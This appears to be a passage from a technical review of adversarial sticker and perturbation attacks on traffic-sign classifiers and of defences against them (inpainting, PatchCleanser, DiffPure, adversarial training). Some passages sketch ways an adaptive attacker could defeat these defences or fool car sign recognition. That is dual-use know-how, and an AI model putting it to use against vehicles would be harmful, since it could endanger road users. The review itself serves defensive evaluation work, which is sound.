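Ji and colleagues then printed patched signs on A4 paper and photographed them in daylight with a phone. The patch fooled the classifier it was designed for in 78.3% of cases, and three other classifiers in 43% to 52%. The 78.3% figure is a poor estimate of how often the attack would work on a road. The photographs were taken from only 0.5 to 1.5 metres away, and the attack already worked less well as the distance grew. Each print was a small picture of a whole sign with the patch included, rather than a sticker on a real sign. They had also chosen the examples that transferred best between networks.

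It is also unclear how inconspicuous the patch would be. Ji and colleagues used similarity formulas to compare images, and their loss function allowed a colour difference of 12 on a scale where they describe 10 or more as clearly noticeable.

### What worked on real cars

Sign recognition in cars on sale has proved harder to fool than research models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks worked reliably against certain functions of these systems but not others, and the overall success rate was much lower than expected.

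A likely reason is what the study calls spatial memorisation. Once the car has recognised a sign, it remembers the sign for a stretch of road, even if later frames don't show it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to succeed in every frame before the car passes it. If an attack hid the sign in 95% of frames, and the frames were independent, the chance of hiding it in 30 frames in a row would be

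0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21.

Real frames aren't independent. A sticker that works in one frame will often work in the next, so the true chance would probably be higher. Memory could also help an attacker who wants a false reading, because a wrong speed limit stored after one bad frame could outlast that frame.

The low success rate doesn't show that these cars would withstand an attack designed for them. Car makers don't usually publish their models, so an attacker has to rely on a sticker transferring from some other classifier. In Ji and colleagues' printed tests, moving to another classifier cut the success rate from 78% to about half. Someone who extracted a car's own model could design the sticker against it. An attacker also needs only one attack that works on the target car, so the reliable successes still matter.

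### Finding the sticker and painting over it

A GAN can defend against stickers without rebuilding the whole sign. In *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, Chen and Wei (2023) trained a network to find the sticker and fill in what it covers. Because the network does not change the rest of the image, it can keep details that would be lost by projecting the whole image onto a generator's range.

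The localising part has two branches. One looks for the sticker's edges, where the colours change abruptly. The other looks for a region with unusually large values in the network's internal features, which adversarial patches often cause. The inpainting part then fills the region, starting from the average colour and contrast of its immediate surroundings. When Chen and Wei painted the region black instead, accuracy under one attack was 73.9%, compared with 92.9% for the full system.

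They trained the system as a GAN. The localiser and the inpainter together form the generator, and a discriminator judges the repaired images. The generator's loss also includes the differences between the repaired image and the original sign, both in pixels and in features from VGG19, a standard image classifier. The discriminator makes the inpainter's training adversarial, but the attacks in the training data were fixed in advance rather than adapted to the defence.

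Chen and Wei tested the system on 800 of the larger images from the German benchmark, each at least 90 × 90 pixels. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier, which scored 97.4% on unaltered signs without the defence and 95.5% with it. AdvP and LaVAN compute the sticker's contents, while Meaningful Stickers uses ordinary stickers and searches only for the best place to put them.

| Attack | Share of image covered | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with it |
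|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful Stickers | 2% | 46.1% | 90.6% |
| Meaningful Stickers | 3% | 32.0% | 87.8% |
| Meaningful Stickers | 5% | 29.5% | 83.9% |
| AdvP | 2% | 68.9% | 93.4% |
| AdvP | 3% | 20.4% | 93.4% |
| AdvP | 5% | 2.4% | 91.3% |
| LaVAN | 2% | 70.1% | 92.1% |
| LaVAN | 3% | 29.0% | 91.0% |
| LaVAN | 5% | 2.6% | 89.1% |

These are large gains, and accuracy on unaltered signs falls by only about two points. But Chen and Wei trained the defence on stickers from the same attacks they tested it against. They found that it transferred well between AdvP and LaVAN, whose stickers have similar shapes, but did much worse when the shape was unfamiliar or the edges were smoother. The ring around the rim that Ji and colleagues designed has an unusual shape and colours that blend into the sign, so it would be a good test of the defence.

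Unlike Salek and colleagues, Chen and Wei also tried an adaptive attack. They combined AdvP and LaVAN with BPDA, which replaces a defence with a simpler function when computing gradients. With stickers covering 5% of the image, accuracy was 89.4% against AdvP and 88.0% against LaVAN, compared with 92.9% in similar tests where the attacker ignored the defence.

This may not have been the strongest possible attack. Chen and Wei don't describe the simpler function they used. If it treated the repaired image as equal to the input, as the basic form of BPDA does, its gradient would show how to change the sticker's colours to fool the classifier but not how to keep the localiser from finding the sticker. The colours hardly matter once the localiser has found it. Because the defence is a neural network, an attacker should be able to compute gradients through it directly and add a loss term that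 makes the sticker harder to find, with smoother edges as an obvious starting point.

Chen and Wei also tried the method on a detector, which AR-GAN can't protect. Stickers cut the detector's mean average precision, a score for finding signs and naming them correctly, from 0.89 to between 0.18 and 0.25. The defence raised it to between 0.44 and 0.51. They used only 50 test images, so these figures are rough.

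### Removing the sticker in one stage

Enan and Chowdhury use a GAN to remove the sticker in a single stage, instead of locating it and then repairing the image. They designed the defence to work with any classifier and on stickers of different sizes, without prior knowledge of what the sticker looks like. Their March 2025 abstract reports that the defence improved accuracy under attack by up to 80.8%, and overall accuracy across the signs they considered by 58%.

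The abstract doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains. If 80.8 is a gain in points, the undefended classifier scored at most 19.2% in that test. If it is relative, it could mean a rise from 50% to 90.4%. The abstract also doesn't indicate that the attacker knew about the defence, so the figures are best read as results against an unaware attacker. A later version of the abstract by Enan and Chowdhury changes the gains to "up to 90%" and 55%, with the same ambiguity.

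The clearest advantage of this approach over a latent search is speed. Wizwand's *Traffic Sign Classification on Customized Traffic Sign Dataset*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists an average of 0.9 milliseconds per image for the single-stage defence and 1,453 milliseconds for PAD, an existing patch defence. At 0.9 milliseconds per image, a car could clean every frame. The page describes the dataset only as "customized", so these timings need to be repeated on public images and on a car's own computer.

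Many defences also make assumptions about the sticker that an attacker can ignore. *Saliuitl* (2025) points out that defences which detect and repair patches generally assume a single patch, often of a certain size and shape. A fair test would include two or three separate stickers, long thin ones and rings, all applied realistically. *REAP* (2023) provides a digital benchmark of over 14,000 signs in real street photographs and fits each patch to the sign's angle and lighting. This costs far less than putting stickers on real signs, but it doesn't replace a road test.

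### Masking the image twice

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the answer for a given image, so the tester doesn't have to guess what an adaptive attacker might try. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal introduced in 2022, provides such a proof for patches and works with any classifier. It covers different parts of the image with blank squares and compares the classifier's answers, without using a GAN or trying to find the sticker.

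Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied it to the German benchmark. They assumed one square sticker covering 2.4% of the image, or 5 × 5 pixels in a 32 × 32 image. If a 60 cm sign filled the image, the sticker would be about 9 cm wide. They used 36 square masks in a 6 × 6 grid, each 9 × 9 pixels and placed 5 pixels apart. The spacing ensures that at least one mask completely covers the sticker, wherever it is. To classify an image, the system works as follows:

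1. Apply each of the 36 masks on its own and classify the result.
2. If all 36 answers agree, return that answer.
3. Otherwise, note the most common answer. For each mask that gave a different one, add every other mask in turn and classify the image with both masks on it.
4. If a dissenting mask keeps giving its own answer whichever second mask joins it, return that answer.
5. If no dissenting mask passes this check, return the most common answer.

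A tester can certify an unaltered image if the classifier labels it correctly under each mask alone and under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, there are 36 single masks and 630 pairs to check, for a total of 666 cases.

To see why this is a guarantee, suppose an attacker puts a sticker on a sign that has passed the check, and let A be a mask that covers the sticker. Under A, the image is identical to the unaltered image under the same mask, so the classifier's answer is right, and it stays right whichever second mask the system adds.

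If all 36 answers agree, they match mask A's answer, which is right. No mask with a wrong answer can pass step 4, because adding A hides the sticker and restores the right answer. If the most common answer is wrong, A's answer differs from it and A passes step 4, so the system can return A's right answer. If the most common answer is right, every different answer is wrong, so the masks that gave those answers fail step 4 and the system returns the most common answer in step 5.

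Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass this check. The check requires the correct label and an image without a sticker. A car has neither, so it can't determine whether the guarantee applies to the sign in front of it.

### Why signs need special training

With normally trained classifiers, Saxena and colleagues certified only 1.7% of the test images using a small network and 4.8% using ResNet-50. On the small network, a single mask caused about 3% errors at the edge of the image and 50% to 59% over the centre. An image loses its certificate if the classifier gets any of the 666 cases wrong. A mask over the centre can hide the digits of a speed limit, and none of the 651 speed-limit images was certified.

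They therefore trained the classifier on images with two of the defence's masks applied. Half the time, they took the first mask from the 16 nearest the centre, so that the classifier trained more on the hardest cases. Otherwise they chose both masks at random from all 36. The defence stayed the same, so the proof still holds.

They tested both versions on 2,000 images from the German benchmark. The table gives percentages of these images.

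| Classifier and training | Unaltered signs, with defence | Certified | Patched signs, no defence | Patched signs, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Small network, mask-aware | 93.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, normal | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

Without the new training, PatchCleanser slightly lowered accuracy on patched signs, because the masks caused more errors than they prevented. The training raised ResNet-50's certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered signs by 2.4 points.

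The 85.7% is the accuracy under one computed patch per image, placed at random and designed to fool the classifier without the defence. An adaptive attacker might reduce accuracy further, but no single square patch within the size limit can push it below 60.0% on these images. The accuracy under the best possible attack therefore lies between the two figures. It could be well below 85.7%, because the attack tested was fairly mild. That attack left the normally trained ResNet-50 at 76.6% without a defence, whereas stickers covering 3% of the image cut the accuracy of Chen and Wei's undefended ResNet-50 to between 20% and 32%.

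The total also doesn't show which signs are protected, because Saxena and colleagues don't report certified accuracy by type of sign. Of the 2,000 images, 651 showed speed limits and 1,349 showed other signs, so all 1,200 images on which ResNet-50 was certified could have shown other signs. Mask-aware training probably did help with some speed limits, but when two masks hide nearly all of a number, the classifier can get it right only by luck or from something else in the picture, such as the background. A breakdown by class would show whether the guarantee covers the signs for which a GAN defence is also weakest.

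### What the guarantee costs and leaves out

PatchCleanser runs the classifier 36 times if all the first answers agree, 71 times if the answer under one mask differs, and at most 666 times. At one millisecond per run, this would take between 0.04 and 0.67 seconds in sequence. A graphics processor can do many of these runs in parallel, which it cannot do with the steps of AR-GAN's search. Saxena and colleagues note that later work has made PatchCleanser more efficient.

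Larger stickers need larger masks, because each mask has to be as wide as the sticker plus the spacing between masks, minus one pixel. With a spacing of 5 pixels, a 10 × 10 pixel sticker would need 14 × 14 pixel masks, and two of them could cover 38% of the image. Far fewer signs would then pass all the checks.

The guarantee also covers only one square sticker. If two stickers are far apart, no single mask hides both, so the proof no longer applies. Nor does it apply to the ring that Ji and colleagues designed, because the ring surrounds the whole sign. The defence might still give the right answer in these cases, but Saxena and colleagues didn't test them.

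They trained each model only once, so another run might give a somewhat different certified accuracy. They also trained on 26,640 images, about two-thirds of those available in the benchmark, so using more of them might improve the results.

All their patches were digital, which matters more for the 85.7% than for the 60.0%. A printed sticker may lose some of its effect through the camera, or an attacker may design a more effective one. The certificate holds for any colours inside the square, so it allows for fading, glare on the sticker and printing errors. However, the whole sticker must fit inside the assumed square in the camera image and must not change the pixels around it, for example by casting a shadow.

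## Comparing diffusion models and adversarial training

A car maker that wants protection against small digital perturbations can use a diffusion model instead of a GAN to clean the image. It can also use adversarial training to make the classifier itself harder to fool, which requires no cleaning. Researchers have tested both approaches much more rigorously than they have tested AR-GAN.

### Adding noise and then removing it

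A diffusion model is a network that removes random noise from images. During training, the developer adds a known amount of noise to ordinary images and trains the network to estimate it. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned this into a defence called DiffPure, which starts from the incoming image:

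1. Mix the image *x* with noise: *x*ₜ = √α · *x* + √(1 − α) · *u*. Here *u* is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains.
2. Estimate the noise with the network, remove a small part of it, and add a little fresh noise.
3. Repeat step 2 until the noise level reaches zero, which takes about 100 steps for CIFAR-10 photographs.
4. Classify the result with an ordinary classifier, which needs no retraining.

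The noise is meant to mask the perturbation, and the network then fills in what an ordinary image would probably contain. With a standard noise schedule, α is about 0.9 on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for these models, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels on the 0–255 scale, about five times an attack budget of 8/255.

That doesn't erase the perturbation, though. As in the linear example, random noise on 3,072 values mostly cancels out, whereas the attacker's changes add up. The largest perturbation within this budget has an L2 norm about ten times the noise's standard deviation, so a program that knew the original image and the perturbation could still tell almost without error whether the perturbation was there. Nie and colleagues proved that attacked and unaltered images become statistically more alike as the noise increases,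 but they didn't prove that the images are alike enough at the noise level DiffPure uses.

More noise would hide the perturbation better, but also more of the image's content. In their tests, robust accuracy rose and then fell as they added noise, and the best level differed between three kinds of attack. A defender therefore has to tune the noise level, much like the length of AR-GAN's search.

### Why diffusion looked better than a GAN

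Earlier purification methods had usually done worse than adversarial training. Nie and colleagues mention mode collapse and too little randomness as likely reasons in the case of GANs. Diffusion models reproduce the variety of their training images better, and the noise they add at every step makes the cleaned image harder for an attacker to predict. When Nie and colleagues removed the noise without adding any back, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 39.9%, compared with 70.6% for the random version.

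"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" also compares DiffPure with StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates realistic faces. One classifier detected glasses and another detected smiles. The attacks had an L-infinity budget of 16/255. They used BPDA, which replaces the defence with a simpler function when computing gradients, and averaged over the defence's randomness. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

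| Defence | Glasses, unaltered | Glasses, attacked | Smiles, unaltered | Smiles, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, latent search | 97.8 | 10.8 | 93.5 | 3.4 |
| GAN, encoder followed by search | 99.4 | 26.4 | 93.7 | 0.8 |
| GAN, encoder only | 94.0 | 75.0 | 90.6 | 40.4 |
| DiffPure | 93.8 | 90.6 | 87.6 | 59.1 |

The first row is the closest to AR-GAN, since both use a latent search and have only two classes. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a score of 3.4% means the attacker could almost always force the wrong answer. The comparison isn't exact, because the search in the first row minimised a perceptual distance instead of the squared pixel error and used a separate latent vector for each layer of the generator. Separate vectors give the generator more freedom to reproduce a perturbation than AR-GAN's single short vector does.

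In three of the four rows, the figures for DiffPure and the encoder are probably too favourable, or at least uncertain. BPDA later proved to be a weak attack on diffusion, and an attacker could compute exact gradients through an encoder because it is an ordinary network. The latent search alone had already failed, so a stronger attack could hardly change that conclusion.

### Stronger attacks on DiffPure

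Nie and colleagues tried to attack the whole system. Computing a gradient through every step normally requires too much memory, so they used the adjoint method, which recomputes the intermediate images by solving a second equation backwards. Against AutoAttack with these gradients, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design without extra training data.

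Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that numerical errors in the adjoint method were weakening the attack. They computed gradients through a shorter process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, while the defence still ran in full. Although these gradients are approximate, PGD lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 46.8% with them, compared with 74.4% with adjoint gradients. AutoAttack was weaker than PGD with the new gradients, leaving accuracy at 63.6%.

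Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, reached almost the same figure with a different method. They stored the image after each step and recomputed the network's internal values one step at a time, so memory use hardly grew with the number of steps. To stop the gradient from vanishing or exploding during backpropagation, they added a second loss. It measures the difference between images from the noise-removal and noise-adding stages at the same noise level, and the attack tries to increase that difference. Because this loss applies at many points in the process, some of its gradients pass back through only a few steps.

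The table shows how much DiffPure's measured accuracy depends on the attack. All figures are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, and DiffPure scored 89.0% on unaltered images.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the classifier alone | 89.6% |
| Square Attack, queries only | 85.4% |
| BPDA with averaging | 81.4% |
| AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | 70.6% |
| DiffAttack | 46.9% |
| PGD with gradients from the shorter process | 46.8% |

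On ImageNet, DiffAttack cut DiffPure's accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier from 40.9% to 28.1% at a budget of 4/255. Lee and Kim found larger drops for other purifiers on CIFAR-10. The accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion method, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%, and that of DISCO, which doesn't use diffusion, fell from 47.2% to zero.

These results reverse the original ranking. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure had been about five percentage points ahead of the best comparable adversarially trained classifier, and is now about 18 points behind it. On ImageNet, it went from three points ahead to nearly ten behind. But the same CIFAR-10 classifier scored zero without DiffPure, so diffusion still removes some of the perturbation's effect, although a better attack could lower DiffPure's score again.

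### What this suggests about GANs

AR-GAN's published white-box results probably correspond to the first row of that table, where the attacker ignores the defence. DiffPure also looked almost perfect in that test. Its results show that a defence can score close to its clean accuracy under such an attack and still lose nearly half of that accuracy under a better one, though they don't show how far AR-GAN's accuracy would fall.

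A single adaptive test wouldn't settle the comparison either. Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against adaptive attacks and published how they computed gradients, but still overestimated its accuracy by about 24 points. Their query-only test did not reveal the error, so a high score against query-only attacks is weak evidence that a defence is robust.

Two ideas from the new attacks might also work against AR-GAN. To compute gradients through the full search, an attacker could store every intermediate latent vector, which would take little memory because the vectors are short. Alternatively, the attacker could start from the latent vector found by the full search and compute gradients through only a few further steps, much as Lee and Kim used a shorter process. Neither appears to have been tried on AR-GAN. The second would work only if those few steps respond to changes in the image as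 the full search does.

However, if one purifier fails, another may not. A diffusion model can alter every pixel freely, whereas AR-GAN is constrained by a short latent vector, so AR-GAN might remove more of an attack. The results on faces are more direct evidence against AR-GAN, but they come from a different generator and a different task.

### Whether realistic images are harder to attack

GANs and diffusion models both aim to produce realistic images. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether realism makes an attack harder, using networks that compress an image into a compact code and rebuild it. Two of these networks have a setting for realism, meaning how closely the rebuilt images as a group resemble natural ones. With low realism, the network prioritises matching the original and tends to leave compression artefacts. With high realism, it fills in plausible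 detail, such as the texture of leaves.

For one of these networks, called CRDR, they ran a 400-step PGD attack through the whole system on 5,000 ImageNet images.

| Setting | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low realism | 46.1% | 7.7% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| High realism | 62.0% | 19.2% | 6.5% | 1.3% |

The realistic version did better at every perturbation budget, partly because the classifier is more accurate on its images even without an attack. But at 4/255 it kept 31% of its clean accuracy, compared with 17% for the other version, so realism does seem to make attacks harder. The protection is limited, as both versions had almost completely failed at 16/255.

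Results for Hyperprior, another network in the study, show that an attack through the defence can badly mislead a tester. Its accuracy was 78.9% at 4/255 under the same 400-step attack, and just as high when Räber and colleagues replaced its gradient with random noise. They then trained a separate network to imitate Hyperprior and attacked using that network's gradients, which cut accuracy to 1%.

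Invented detail is also riskier on a speed-limit sign than on a tree. If the digits are unclear, a network trained to produce realistic images may replace them with a sharp, convincing but wrong number. A blurred number could at least lower the classifier's confidence. The study used no traffic signs, so it did not test this risk.

### Training the classifier on attacks

Gai, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *OTAD*, describe adversarial training as minimising the loss in the worst case. In the notation used above for PGD, the problem is

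min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *J*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ].

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss *J* most. In the outer problem, the defender looks for weights θ that keep this worst loss low, averaged over the training images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers usually approximate the solution with PGD. They attack each batch of images using the current weights, then update the weights on the attacked images. With seven PGD steps, this takes about eight gradient computations per batch instead of one.

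Salek and colleagues object that adversarial training works only against known attacks. The defender mainly needs to know the kind and size of the perturbation, because a classifier trained with PGD also gains protection against other ways of computing a perturbation within the same limits. Outside those limits, the protection can disappear. In results that Nie and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on L-infinity attacks scored 49.0% against them at a budget of 8/255, but only 19.2% against an L2 attack with a budget of 1, and 4.8% when the attacker shifted pixels slightly instead of changing their colours.

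The best argument for using a purifier is that it doesn't need retraining for each kind of attack. But a generative model can be hard to train on a small dataset, as Gai and colleagues point out in the case of gene-expression data. AR-GAN's training set is also small, so it may have the same problem.

### Results on traffic signs

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* reports adversarial training on 16 types of American sign from LISA, again at 32 × 32 pixels. Training began with a budget of 4/255, which doubled in stages. The table gives accuracy on the 1,148 validation images under 20-step PGD.

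| Largest budget in training | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 98.7% | 61.6% | 24.7% | 5.1% |
| 4/255 | 99.1% | 91.9% | 56.5% | 12.0% |
| 8/255 | 98.7% | 93.6% | 76.2% | 28.1% |
| 16/255 | 97.0% | 92.5% | 86.8% | 54.0% |
| 32/255 | 65.6% | 50.8% | 46.1% | 36.5% |

Training with perturbations up to 16/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered signs by less than two percentage points and raised accuracy at 8/255 from 24.7% to 86.8%. Training up to 32/255 reduced accuracy on unaltered signs by a third and also lowered accuracy at 16/255. Moderate training probably had little effect on unaltered signs because many signs look very different from one another, but the average may hide larger losses on signs that look alike.

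These scores are lower than AR-GAN's, but they are better evidence of robustness, because there is no separate defence that the attack could leave out and the classifier has to distinguish 16 classes instead of two. The attack could still be stronger. Raising the number of PGD steps from seven to 20 lowered the score at 8/255 by less than a point, but at 16/255 it lowered the score from 64.0% to 54.0%, and more steps might have lowered it further. The tests also used budgets well below AR-GAN's 0.1, which is about 25/255.

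The rectangle training mentioned in the section on stickers comes from the same 2019 study and uses a 7 × 7 pixel rectangle, about 5% of the image. For each training image, the researchers moved a grey rectangle around to find the position that raised the loss most, then used PGD to compute its colours. On 40 stop signs attacked with several small stickers, the ordinary classifier's accuracy was 25%, compared with 42.5% for the one trained on faint perturbations and 90.5% for the one trained on rectangles. Rectangle training lowered accuracy on the unaltered validation signs from 98.7% to 92.5%. A faster way of choosing the position reduced that drop to about three points, but accuracy on the attacked stop signs was then 84%. Unlike the certified patch defence, rectangle training gives no proof of robustness.

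Randomised smoothing offers a provable guarantee against small perturbations. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the right answer has probability *p* on a noisy copy, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no perturbation with an L2 norm below σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*) can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the limit is 1.16. The system has to estimate *p* from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Larger perturbations also require more noise, which can lower accuracy. Covering every L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 on a 32 × 32 image requires an L2 limit of 1.74, and so a σ of at least 0.75 at the same *p*. On the 16 types of LISA sign, smoothing with σ = 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies per answer scored 96.3% on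 unaltered images and 76.1% under an L2 attack of size 1. Raising σ to 1 lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 88.2%. The accuracy under attack was measured with a 20-step attack, not certified, and the description doesn't mention averaging the attack's gradients over the noise.

### Choosing a defence

DiffPure in its original form is too slow for a car. It took 10.6 seconds to clean and classify one CIFAR-10 image on a V100 processor, and a car at 50 km/h travels 147 metres in that time. The one-step diffusion method mentioned earlier is much faster, but the retests above didn't include it. Nie and colleagues also warn that DiffPure can't handle changes to an image's colours, and colour matters a great deal on signs.

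Adversarial training is the more sensible starting point if the defender can state a perturbation budget. It adds no delay, and its effect on signs is easier to measure. A purifier could go in front of the trained classifier, but the evidence for combining them is mixed. Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure improved an adversarially trained classifier, though they used the attack that later proved too weak. Räber and colleagues put a realistic compression network in front of 11 robust classifiers, and it made all of them less accurate. Anyone who adds a GAN should therefore compare the combination with the trained classifier alone, attacking each system as a whole.

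The percentages in the table come from different images and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Published results may exist for the cells marked "Not searched".

| Defence | Knowledge of attacks needed | Clean accuracy | Run time per image | Evidence under adaptive attack | Evidence on traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN with latent search | None to train, some to set the search length | 94.9% (AR-GAN, two classes) | 0.6 seconds | AR-GAN: not found. Defense-GAN: 3% to 5% on digits. StyleGAN2: 1% to 26% on faces | AR-GAN: 92% to 93% at ε = 0.1, probably defence-unaware |
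| Diffusion purification (DiffPure) | None to train, some to set the noise level | 89.0% (CIFAR-10) | 10.6 seconds | 47% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Not searched |
| Realistic compression (CRDR) | None to train | 62.0% (ImageNet) | 0.015 seconds, without the classifier | 19% on ImageNet at 4/255 | Not searched |
| Adversarial training | Kind and size of perturbation | 97.0% (LISA, 16 classes) | No extra time | 87% on LISA at 8/255 | The same LISA tests from 2019; results from 2025 and 2026 not searched |
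| Randomised smoothing | Norm and approximate size | 96.3% (LISA, 16 classes, σ = 0.5) | 1,000 classifier runs | Provable within a limit; 76% measured on LISA at L2 = 1, perhaps with a weak attack | The same LISA tests from 2019; certified results not searched |
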